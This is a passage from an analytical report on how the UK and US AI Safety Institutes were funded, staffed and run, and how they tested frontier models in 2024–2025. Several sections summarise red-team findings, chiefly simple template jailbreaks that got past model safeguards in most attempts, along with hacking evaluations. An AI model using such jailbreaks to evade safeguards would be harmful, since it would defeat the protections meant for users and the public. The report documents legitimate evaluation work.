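The higher totals include other parts of the Commerce Department. In her testimony *Budget Hearing*, Gina Raimondo (2024) asked for an additional $62.1 million for AI across the department. Of this, $47.7 million was for NIST, $8.9 million was for the bureau that enforces export controls, which was to collect reports from AI developers, and $3 million was for the agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The department also requested a chief AI officer and support staff at headquarters, which probably account for the remaining $2.5 million. Replacing NIST's $47.7 million with the rounder $50 million brings the total to $64.4 million, close to the $65 million in the department's published budget.

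Some press reports added to the confusion. Axios' *Biden tech policy wish list* (2024) linked the whole $65 million to the creation of the institute. The trade newsletter WTTL reported $76 million of new AI spending, but the items it listed add up to $61.8 million.

| Amount | Who used it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $47.7 million | NIST | Increase for AI work across NIST, including the institute |
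| $50 million | Locascio | The executive order and the institute together |
| $50 million | Department of Commerce | The institute alone |
| $62.1 million | Raimondo | Increase for AI across the Commerce Department |
| $65 million | Department of Commerce | AI across the Commerce Department |
| $82.7 million | NIST | NIST's existing AI programme plus the increase |

NIST wanted nearly $48 million more for AI. The institute's share of that is unknown but was probably large, and either way its budget would have grown several times over.

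Senate appropriators backed NIST's request in full, according to Robusto, but the House Appropriations Committee proposed $83.5 million less for NIST than the president had requested and $45 million less than it had received in 2024, although the committee said it was increasing the money for research. Neither version became law. In March 2025 Congress extended the 2024 arrangements to the end of September, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026), and NIST did not get its $47.7 million.

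## 2024: how the UK institute hired, paid, found compute and tested models

The UK institute began 2024 with funding that its American counterpart lacked, about £65 million a year according to Viscount Camrose's figures, but its research team could not yet spend much of it. During the year its managers had to recruit researchers, secure flexibility in the Treasury's pay rules, and get AI companies to share models before release.

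### From 23 researchers to more than 30

Hogarth (2024) gave the team's first headcount on 5 February in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report. The institute had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Hogarth also put their combined experience at 168 years, up from 150 in the autumn. If the 168 years cover the same 23 people, the researchers averaged about seven years' experience each, and the team had probably grown by only a few people, from around 20, in the three months since the Bletchley summit.

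Some early recruits had left. David Krueger returned to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury and the institute agreed to find other ways of working together. The main arrival was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check directly. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit saying in July 2023 that the government might never get someone like Irving. Chris Summerfield of Oxford joined at the same time to lead work on AI's effects on society.

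Outside organisations were still doing part of the work for the institute (AISI). Four days later, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) listed "two dozen researchers" and 22 partner organisations, twice as many partners as in October.

On 19 February Saqib Bhatti, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told Parliament that the department's AI Policy Directorate and the institute together had roughly 200 officials. About one in eight were the institute's technical researchers. The total also included teams for regulation, strategy, international relations and British AI capability. Bhatti did not give a separate total for the institute, so the number of its policy and operations staff is unknown.

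By 20 May the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and had promoted Jade Leung to chief technology officer. Some journalists left out the word "technical". BusinessCloud, for example, reported that the institute had 30 staff, a figure that omits non-technical employees.

In November the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and Leung reviewed its first year but did not give a staff number. The team grew by about two researchers a month from February to May. At that rate it would have had about 45 researchers by the end of December, slightly below Hogarth's target, though it may have hired faster in the second half of the year.

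### Double the civil service salary

In August 2024 AISI advertised for a research engineer at £85,000 to £135,000. About half of this was ordinary civil service salary and the rest a "technical talent allowance". A later advertisement, *Research Engineer- Control Team*, gave the full pay scale, which matches the 2024 figures where the two overlap.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
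| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance let the department pay technical staff roughly double without moving them to a higher civil service grade. Levels 6 and 7 even have the same base salary. The posts also fell outside the pay framework for the government's other digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they required deep expertise in frontier AI. The AI Safety Institute tells applicants that the allowance is part of normal monthly pay and that staff can spend it as they like.

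Only the base salary counts towards a pension. In the August advertisement, the department offered an engineer on £85,000 a pension contribution of £11,473, which is 27 percent of the base salary. The same percentage of the full £85,000 would have been about twice as much. This made the package somewhat less generous than it looked, and cheaper for the department.

The job was also temporary, for 12 to 24 months. The department labelled the contract "not fair and open", a civil service term for an appointment exempt from the normal rules of open competition. Applicants still faced up to two technical tests and four interviews. Existing civil servants could join only on loan. People who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules could still apply, because the institute might be able to take them on secondment. Short contracts suited academics who planned to return to a university,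 but the institute would soon have to renew the contracts of much of its team or replace them.

Even at these rates the institute paid less than the companies it was testing. Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Jade Leung*. The institute could have afforded to pay more. Sixty researchers, the top of Hogarth's target, would have cost £8.7 million a year in salaries at £145,000 each, about 13 percent of £65 million. The institute was limited by how far the government would depart from its own pay rules and how many qualified people would accept the resulting salaries.

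### An office in San Francisco

On 20 May 2024 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco that summer. The government said it wanted to recruit AI specialists in the Bay Area, be near the large AI companies there, and work more closely with the United States, according to SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024). A research director would lead the first group of technical staff.

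Recruitment was probably the best of these reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so many of the people who know how to test frontier models live nearby, and some would not move to London for a two-year contract. Testers also need to talk to the companies' engineers, which is easier from nearby. The location was less obviously useful for working with the US government, since NIST is based in Maryland.

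The government did not disclose how many people it would hire for the San Francisco office, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in their November review, so it probably contributed little to the first year's work. British pay may have been an obstacle, because £145,000 is a modest salary for an experienced AI researcher in the Bay Area.

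### Priority access to computers still under construction

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, which consists of two supercomputers. Dawn, at Cambridge, has just over 1,000 Intel processors, and Isambard-AI, at Bristol, has more than 5,000 from Nvidia. In November 2023 the government tripled the resource's budget to £300 million, of which £225 million was for Isambard-AI, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*.

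Neither that announcement nor *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from the national research funder UKRI, set aside a specific number of processor hours for the institute, so the promise is hard to value.

The larger machine, Isambard-AI, was also late. It was due in summer 2024, but the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, dated 30 June 2025, still said it would "soon be fully operational". It formally launched the next month, according to the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity*. Selected researchers could apply to use both computers during a testing phase, under UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, and the institute may have had early access too. For most of 2024, though, the institute's priority access could have covered little more than Dawn and whatever parts of Isambard-AI were already running.

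In May 2024 Hogarth cited a much larger number, a £1.5 billion government investment in computing for AI. He did not break it down, but three programmes come close to that total:

- £300 million for Dawn and Isambard-AI
- £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource further
- £800 million for an "exascale" supercomputer at Edinburgh, about 50 times faster than any machine then in Britain

The new Labour government shelved the second and third of these in August 2024, the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion without putting it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both statements could be true, because one year's underspend would not pay for a supercomputer that takes years to build. The University of Edinburgh had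 already spent £31 million on a building for its machine.

City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that the original £300 million was safe because the government had already distributed it. The decision therefore removed about four-fifths of the computing power that Hogarth had cited, but none that the institute could use at the time. In July 2025 ministers restored most of the plan when the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promised over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource and up to £750 million for Edinburgh. The "more than £1.5 billion" of compute that the institute now advertises presumably includes some of this newer money.

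Compute does not seem to have limited the first year's tests, since the models ran mostly on the companies' own hardware. A shortage would have mattered more for research in which the institute trained or modified models itself.

### Sixteen models, at least three before release

The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that at least three were unreleased at the time: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people who knew about the Gemini test told the magazine that it had revealed no significant new risks. The institute ran some of its tests jointly with its US counterpart.

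Up to 13 of the 16 models were therefore already public. Anyone with an account can test a public model, so the number and depth of those tests depended mainly on staff time. Tests on unreleased models also depended on the developers' consent.

The government learned early that it had little power to make demands of the companies. TIME reported that British negotiators asked for the companies' model weights in 2023, but the companies refused to consider it because weights are their most valuable property. The government dropped the request, which officials privately admitted had been a mistake. Matt Clifford contradicted this account in November 2023, when he told MPs that the government had not asked for weights. TIME's account is more plausible because it came from inside the negotiations and does not flatter the officials involved. The institute was able to do most of what it wanted by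 testing models through a chat interface.

The institute still needed some things for its tests that only the developers could grant. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists among the requirements for a good test a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Without it, testers may be unable to tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is declining to share it, and an attacker who later gets past the refusals could obtain any knowledge the testers missed. The institute also wanted to be able to turn off other safeguards, give the model extra training, and talk regularly to the engineers who knew it best.

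Time was another problem, because a company may be about to release the model. AISI described a pilot system with three levels of testing:

| Level | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Customised prompts, new attacks, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials on human volunteers | Several weeks |

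Worrying results at one level would trigger testing at the next. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. The more reliable methods require more people. In an "uplift" study, for example, researchers give some volunteers an AI model and others only existing tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups perform a task. This shows whether AI would help a novice, but the institute considered it impractical to run such a study in every area of concern.

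To save time, staff wrote and reviewed their test plans and drafts of their reports before they received the model. More researchers would have let the institute prepare more tests in advance and run more of them at once, but would not have given it more time before the model's release.

It is also hard to judge what the private tests achieved, because the institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, for reasons of security and commercial confidentiality. TIME concluded that the institute had not yet proved that its testing could make AI systems safer, which seems fair as of January 2025, at least on the public evidence.

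### What the May 2024 tests found

The institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, after testing five public models in four areas. It identified the models by colour so readers could not tell which company's model had done badly, but each developer received the detailed findings on its own model. AISI (2024) described the methods in enough detail to show what the work involved.

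To test hacking, testers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They gave each model three attempts at each of 83 challenges written for high school students and 12 written for university students. The best models solved more than half of the high school set. On the university set, they could sometimes work out how a compiled file functioned, but made no progress on other types of problem. Public challenges may appear in a model's training data, so experts also wrote ten private ones. The models did about as well on these, which suggests that they had not just memorised the answers.

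The chemistry and biology test had more than 600 private questions written by experts. Specialists with PhDs or relevant work experience also answered them, with access to the web and up to an hour for each question. Most models scored about as well as the specialists, but the comparison group was small, since only two or three people covered three of the four subject areas. The questions tested knowledge and advice, which may not be enough for a person to succeed at an experiment in a laboratory. The institute said it was working on longer planning tasks and uplift studies.

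The institute tested whether three models could act without human supervision by giving them software tasks and the tools to write and run code. Two completed 20 to 40 percent of the tasks that would take a human engineer less than an hour, and the third completed fewer than 10 percent. None finished a task that would take a person more than four hours. The models tended to plan well at first but failed to check their work or correct early mistakes.

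To check whether its own software had caused these weak results, the institute ran it on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. The software scored 25 percent, compared with 32 percent for the best system. A team of about 30 had thus built tools close to the best available, which makes its negative findings more credible.

The models did worst on safeguards. Testers asked four of them openly harmful questions, first directly and then with simple tricks, such as putting the question in a prepared template. When asked directly, most models usually refused, though one complied with up to 28 percent of the institute's private questions. With the tricks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The tricks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers may well have been accurate too.

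Staffing was the limiting factor throughout. The models were public, the attacks used only the ordinary interface, and the longest software tasks needed only moderate computing power. But people had to write hundreds of questions, recruit specialists to answer them, and check the AI model that did much of the marking. That model almost never passed an answer that experts considered wrong, but its marks often differed from theirs on which answers were partly right.

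The test results soon became outdated. Models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 9 percent of the time in late 2023, and the AI Security Institute later put the rate at 50 percent. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. By 2026, according to the institute, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months. An institute that wants to keep up has to keep writing harder tests, so it still needs staff after it finishes a set of tests.

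### Free software and an international report

The institute wrote its tests in Inspect, a software library that it released for free in May 2024. Inspect handles the parts that most tests share: sending prompts to a model, giving it tools, holding multi-turn conversations and marking the answers. This lets testers concentrate on the questions. The institute also released dozens of ready-made tests for it. Ilott and Leung wrote in November that other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect.

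Inspect, which the institute had built for its own use anyway, was probably the best value of the first year's products. It needed a few good engineers, almost no compute and no permission from developers, and it spread the institute's methods to organisations the institute did not have to pay.

A different group of staff worked on the international scientific report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The institute provided the secretariat and published an interim version in May 2024, with the final version due before the Paris summit in early 2025. The work needed cooperation from the governments and academics involved, and officials who could manage a large international project. It did not need computing power or access to unreleased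 models, because the report summarised existing research.

### £8.5 million for outside researchers

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Donelan announced £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic" safety, meaning how society can cope with problems such as deepfakes and unexpected system failures as hospitals, energy companies and others adopt AI. The institute tests one model at a time, so its own tests would miss many of these problems.

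The programme opened in October, after the change of government, with two public research funders as partners. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase at £4 million, for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. British organisations could apply until 26 November and include foreign partners. The winners were due to receive their funding in February 2025, nine months after Donelan's announcement.

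The £4 million limited how many projects the first phase could support. A £200,000 grant would pay one or two researchers for about a year, which was enough to study how AI might fail in a hospital but not to run a programme to test frontier models. In 2024 itself, the scheme was limited by the time officials needed to design it, open it and choose the winners. The institute was also offering bounties for new tests and inviting outside researchers to collaborate on safeguards. Both gave it access to skills it had not managed to hire.

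## 2024 to January 2025: the US institute's small team and the joint model tests

The US institute began hiring in February 2024, eight months after Ian Hogarth started recruiting for Britain's Taskforce. It had no budget until March and at most $10 million a year after that. Even so, by December it had tested two unreleased models jointly with the UK institute, which had far more money and had started this kind of work earlier.

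### Seven leaders

Neither the director, Elizabeth Kelly, nor the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from a company that built frontier models. Kelly was a lawyer who had worked on economic policy at the White House and had earlier helped build a start-up. Tabassi had led NIST's work on its AI Risk Management Framework. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she was to run the institute's main technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models.

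Paul Christiano joined the US institute as head of AI safety in April 2024 to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He already knew the institute's British partner, having launched the testing group ARC Evals, which worked with the British Taskforce in 2023, and sat on the Taskforce's advisory board.

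The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named four other leaders at the same time:

- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, who had helped manage a Commerce Department agency with 300 staff
- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, an anthropologist who had run research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies
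- Rob Reich, senior adviser, a Stanford political scientist who was to handle relations with civil society groups
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, who came from the White House science office

Most of the seven worked in management, strategy or outside relations, which is normal for a new government office, but it meant that testing depended on people the institute had not yet hired. Axios, which first reported the April appointments, pointed out that NIST was short of money and that staff alone would not be enough.

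The department did not say which of the seven would work full-time. Reich was to take "public service leave" from Stanford, which suggests that he set aside most of his university work. The department still described Russell as director of an AI division at the University of Southern California, so he may have kept that post. It mentioned no outside jobs for the other five, who were probably full-time.

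### Perhaps 20 to 30 staff

NIST does not appear to have published a headcount for the institute by January 2025. The closest figure is in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written before a meeting of ten such bodies that November. It estimated that the "more established" institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each, most of them technical experts, and based this partly on private conversations with officials.

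The UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May, which is outside that range. The range probably fits the US institute better, since CSIS counted it among the most established, but the estimate covers several countries and could be wrong for any one of them. If it is right for the US institute, staff there made up less than 1 percent of NIST's 3,400 employees.

Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025. Probation usually lasts a year in US agencies, so these employees had joined since February 2024. It also applies to the government's own employees, so it seems that the institute had hired most of its team directly rather than relying mainly on people on loan.

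At roughly $200,000 a year for a senior scientist, including benefits, 25 people would have cost $5 million, half of the US institute's maximum funding. Fifty would have used all of it, leaving nothing for contracts, travel or computing. Money limited hiring much less at the UK institute, which could have paid 60 researchers its top salary with less than a fifth of its yearly funding.

### Pay and hiring rules

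Federal salaries were a separate constraint. The General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, was capped at $191,900 in 2024, even in the most expensive cities. NIST uses its own, broader pay bands, but the same ceiling normally applies. Agencies can seek exceptions for a few very hard-to-fill posts, but the institute did not disclose whether it had any exceptions.

The US pay ceiling was close to the UK institute's top advertised salary of £145,000, or about $185,000 at 2024 exchange rates. The UK institute needed a special allowance to reach a level that the ordinary US scale already permitted. Differences in official pay therefore explain little of the gap between the two institutes. But the US salary was probably less attractive to potential recruits, because AI companies in the United States were bidding for them. When Kelly's interviewer at CSIS suggested in July 2024 that her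 recruits could be earning vastly more elsewhere, she agreed and praised the number of "patriots in this field". She also said the institute was recruiting from MIT and Stanford.

Ordinary federal hiring is slow. An agency must advertise a post, rate the applicants and give preference to military veterans, which can take months. Most of these jobs are also open only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. There were some faster routes:

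- In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, let agencies hire for several kinds of AI job without the usual rating and ranking.
- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to borrow people from universities and some non-profits for up to two years at a time.
- Agencies can appoint outside experts for temporary or part-time work.

The institute did not publish a breakdown of how its staff joined. It assembled a small testing team within about eight months, so the hiring rules did not prevent fast recruitment on that scale. They might have been a greater obstacle if Congress had approved the extra $47.7 million that NIST wanted for its AI work, because the agency would then have had 44 more posts to fill.

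### The August 2024 agreements

In late July, before it had tested any models, the institute published draft guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of their models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly told CSIS a few days later that the institute hoped to begin testing models before release "in the months ahead". She said all the leading developers had committed to take part.

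On 29 August the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set out how the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work closely with the UK institute on suggesting safety improvements.

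Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Either company could have stopped sharing its models at any time. The companies also had little reason to give an unreleased model to an office where nobody could test it. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, recalled wondering in 2023 who in the US government was qualified to test one. Hiring Christiano and a few engineers probably helped the institute more in these negotiations than several million dollars would have.

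### How the joint tests worked

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. The Claude tests were the first time they had shared results from parallel testing of an unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Although the tests were called joint, each institute ran its own, and they compared methods and helped each other interpret the results.

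In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer through the testers' software. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with its next action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual machine, added the result to the record and prompted the model for another action. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

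Staff first tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks and reviewed the results by hand. If the model failed because of a confusing prompt or a broken tool, they fixed the problem before running the full set. This stage takes up skilled people's time.

The tests needed little computing power. The institutes accessed at least the comparison models through commercial services, and spent far less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost. NIST did not say what computers the US institute owned or rented, but the institute could have done this kind of work with an ordinary cloud account.

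Both institutes said only that they had each model for a "limited period". The US institute's agreement with Anthropic was less than eight weeks old when the upgraded Sonnet came out, so the institute can hardly have had the model for longer than that under the agreement, and probably had it for much less.

### The results

The table shows each main score beside the best comparison model's score. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

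| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
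| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

To test hacking ability, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 that its staff and outside experts had written privately. Both counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The UK institute also rated each task by the skill level it required, such as "apprentice", which means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

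Many of the differences between models are too small to mean much. The Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so Sonnet's lead of 36 to 29 percent is a difference of one task. It also trailed by one task on the American challenges, solving 13 against 14. Sonnet more clearly outperformed its predecessor at exploiting known weaknesses at the non-expert level, scoring 82 percent against 59 percent on 17 tasks. Every model failed the three hardest British tasks.

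The UK institute also had a specialist work with Sonnet on tasks, including some Sonnet had failed alone. The specialist gave it hints or corrected it when it went off course, to find out how much human help it needed. This method is closer to how a real attacker would use a model, but it takes an expert's time for every task. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) listed three tasks for this part of the Sonnet tests.

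Only the US institute published biology results. It gave Sonnet about 1,170 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills. The model did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and cloning, a method of copying pieces of DNA. It roughly matched them on reading tables and slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences. The institute gave it programming tools that biologists use for the sequence questions, and it did significantly worse without them, so a test without tools would have underestimated what a real user could get from the model. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools.

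Both institutes tested Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used public jailbreaks, and the UK institute added some of its own. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute got past the safeguards in most cases and the UK institute did so routinely. The o1 tests did not cover safeguards, and the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

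o1's clearest gain was in hacking. It solved three cryptography challenges in the American set that no other model had solved. Its weaker scores elsewhere are hard to interpret, because the early version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers changed their software to help it recover from these errors, but a version with the faults fixed might have scored higher.

The two official accounts of the o1 test also differ. In their technical report on the model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put its success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 46 percent, equal to the best comparison model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary of the same work, gives 36 percent. Sonnet had scored 36 percent a month earlier, and the summary reuses some wording from the Sonnet announcement, so the lower figure for o1 may be a copying error, and the technical report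 is the safer source.

Another reason to treat the scores cautiously is that a model's score may change between tests. In November, Sonnet scored 57 percent on the US institute's test of improving machine learning programs. In December, the best comparison model scored only 49 percent on the same test. If the institute ran Sonnet again for the o1 test, Sonnet's score fell by at least eight points, through chance or changes in the testers' software.

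The institutes called the findings preliminary and wrote that nobody should read them as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. They expected users to find ways to get more out of both models, and thought that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions. They gave their initial findings to the companies before release, but did not report whether either company changed anything as a result. OpenAI later said that its work with the two institutes had led to real improvements in security, citing joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, among other examples.

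### Public benchmarks and private tests

The US institute relied on public benchmarks in all four areas of the Sonnet test, while the UK institute wrote many of its own tasks. This is probably the clearest sign of the institutes' difference in resources. A public benchmark comes with questions, answers and often human scores for comparison, so a few engineers can adapt it in weeks. Writing private tasks requires specialists in each subject, and the UK institute had been paying for such work since 2023.

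A serious drawback of public tasks is that they may be in a model's training data. Outsiders can also run them once a model is public, so a government adds less by running them. The American biology questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and the institute suggested that laboratory studies with human volunteers would be a better guide to real risks. It had no time to run one before a release, and probably not enough money to run many.

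The US institute also fixed bugs in some of the Cybench challenges, built the biology tools and reviewed the model's errors in detail. It rebuilt the hacking test for o1 to run on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Kelly had said in July that her staff were drawing on sets of tests the British had built, so the American team saved money by starting from work Britain had already paid for.

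Comparing the two teams doesn't isolate the effect of funding. The UK institute had been hiring for eight months longer, which alone would have given it more time to write tasks. It also withheld its biology findings, so the published results understate what it did. Still, the evidence suggests that a team of a few dozen with good free tools could cover the same broad areas as a better-funded partner, while the partner did more of the work that was slow and expensive to create.

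The arrangement was also a somewhat inefficient division of labour, because both institutes tested hacking, software skills and, for Sonnet, safeguards. If saving money had been the main aim, each could have taken two areas. But running different tests on the same abilities let them check each other's results, which was useful when the methods were so new.

In October and November, the US institute joined the UK and Singapore institutes in testing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model, on three public benchmarks. The technical staff met every week. NIST acknowledged that they knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new, but the purpose was to learn how to run a test together. This was a reasonable way to prepare for future cooperation, but it took up time while the US institute was also testing Sonnet.

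### Borrowing experts from other departments

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet results came out, the institute announced the TRAINS taskforce for testing AI's risks to national security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute would chair it and the first members were:

- the Department of Defense, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
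- the Department of Energy, along with ten of the national laboratories it funds
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency, known as CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The members were to develop new tests, attack models together and assess risks in fields that included nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, infrastructure and conventional weapons. NIST could not have hired experts in all of these fields on $10 million. In some fields, no budget would have been enough, because the government keeps the relevant knowledge secret. Someone testing whether a model would help to design a nuclear weapon needs to know which answers are right, and most of the people who know that work for the Energy Department.

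In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the models' attempts at the hacking challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might achieve in a real operation. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The specialists' input partly made up for the use of public benchmarks, since a specialist can tell whether success in a competition would matter outside it.

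The agencies also promised "technical infrastructure". The Energy Department's laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so this could have given the institute access to far more computing power than it could afford. But NIST did not announce any allocation of computer time or disclose how many people would take part or for how many hours. One of the ten laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced its membership in December (PNNL (2024)).

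The institute had no authority over these bodies, and their experts had other jobs. It could ask the NSA for a week of a specialist's time but could not count on getting it when a company offered a model at short notice. It also needed its own engineers to build the tests and produce transcripts for the specialists to read. Most of those engineers had been in their jobs for less than a year when the administration changed in January 2025.

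## 2025 onward: departures, a new name and a flat $10 million in the US

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and soon revoked the Biden executive order that had given NIST its AI duties. The US institute remained in place, but both it and NIST were losing leaders. Laurie Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, and Elizabeth Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving the institute. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, seemed supportive of NIST. Meyer reported that Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI at his confirmation hearing, and said he wanted "light-touch" American standards that the rest of the world would follow.

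### 500 planned dismissals, 73 actual ones

On 19 February, the day after the Senate confirmed Lutnick, news broke that NIST was preparing to fire up to about 500 probationary employees, roughly one in seven of its staff. Some received verbal notice the same day, although officials had not settled the final number, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

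The institute was unusually exposed to job cuts because most of its staff had joined within the past year. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described it as "gutted" before anyone had lost a job. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the savings would be trivial. He was right, since the institute could receive less than 1 percent of NIST's budget.

The dismissals on 3 March were much smaller. NIST fired 73 probationary employees, about 2 percent of its workforce. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidize semiconductor factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but described the 42 as hired under a provision of the Act meant for scientific, engineering and professional experts. The two descriptions are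 not fully consistent, and neither outlet said how many of the other 31 worked for the institute. If Axios was right, the institute's testers all kept their jobs in this round.

It is unclear why the number fell so far. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, and the office had rewritten its guidance to say it was not requiring dismissals. The ruling did not cover NIST, but managers there may have become more cautious.

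The figure of 73 also excludes resignations. NIST has not published how many people the institute lost in 2025, and Kelly's is the only departure from it named in these reports. Even a few resignations could have been serious, since five would have removed a fifth of a team of perhaps 25. The threat of dismissal probably did some damage too. The institute had been asking people to give up much higher salaries for public service, and in February 2025 many who had accepted learned that they might lose their jobs within days.

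### A new name and more duties

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but according to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security for too long, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

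The institute's work changed less than the rhetoric about it, and its engineers could continue much the same tests under the new name. Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Hacking and biology were already main subjects of its tests in 2024. The larger addition was foreign AI, including the risk that other governments might use their countries' models to influence Americans. In slides for its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) said the institute would stay inside the agency and work with the AI programmes in its Information Technology Laboratory.

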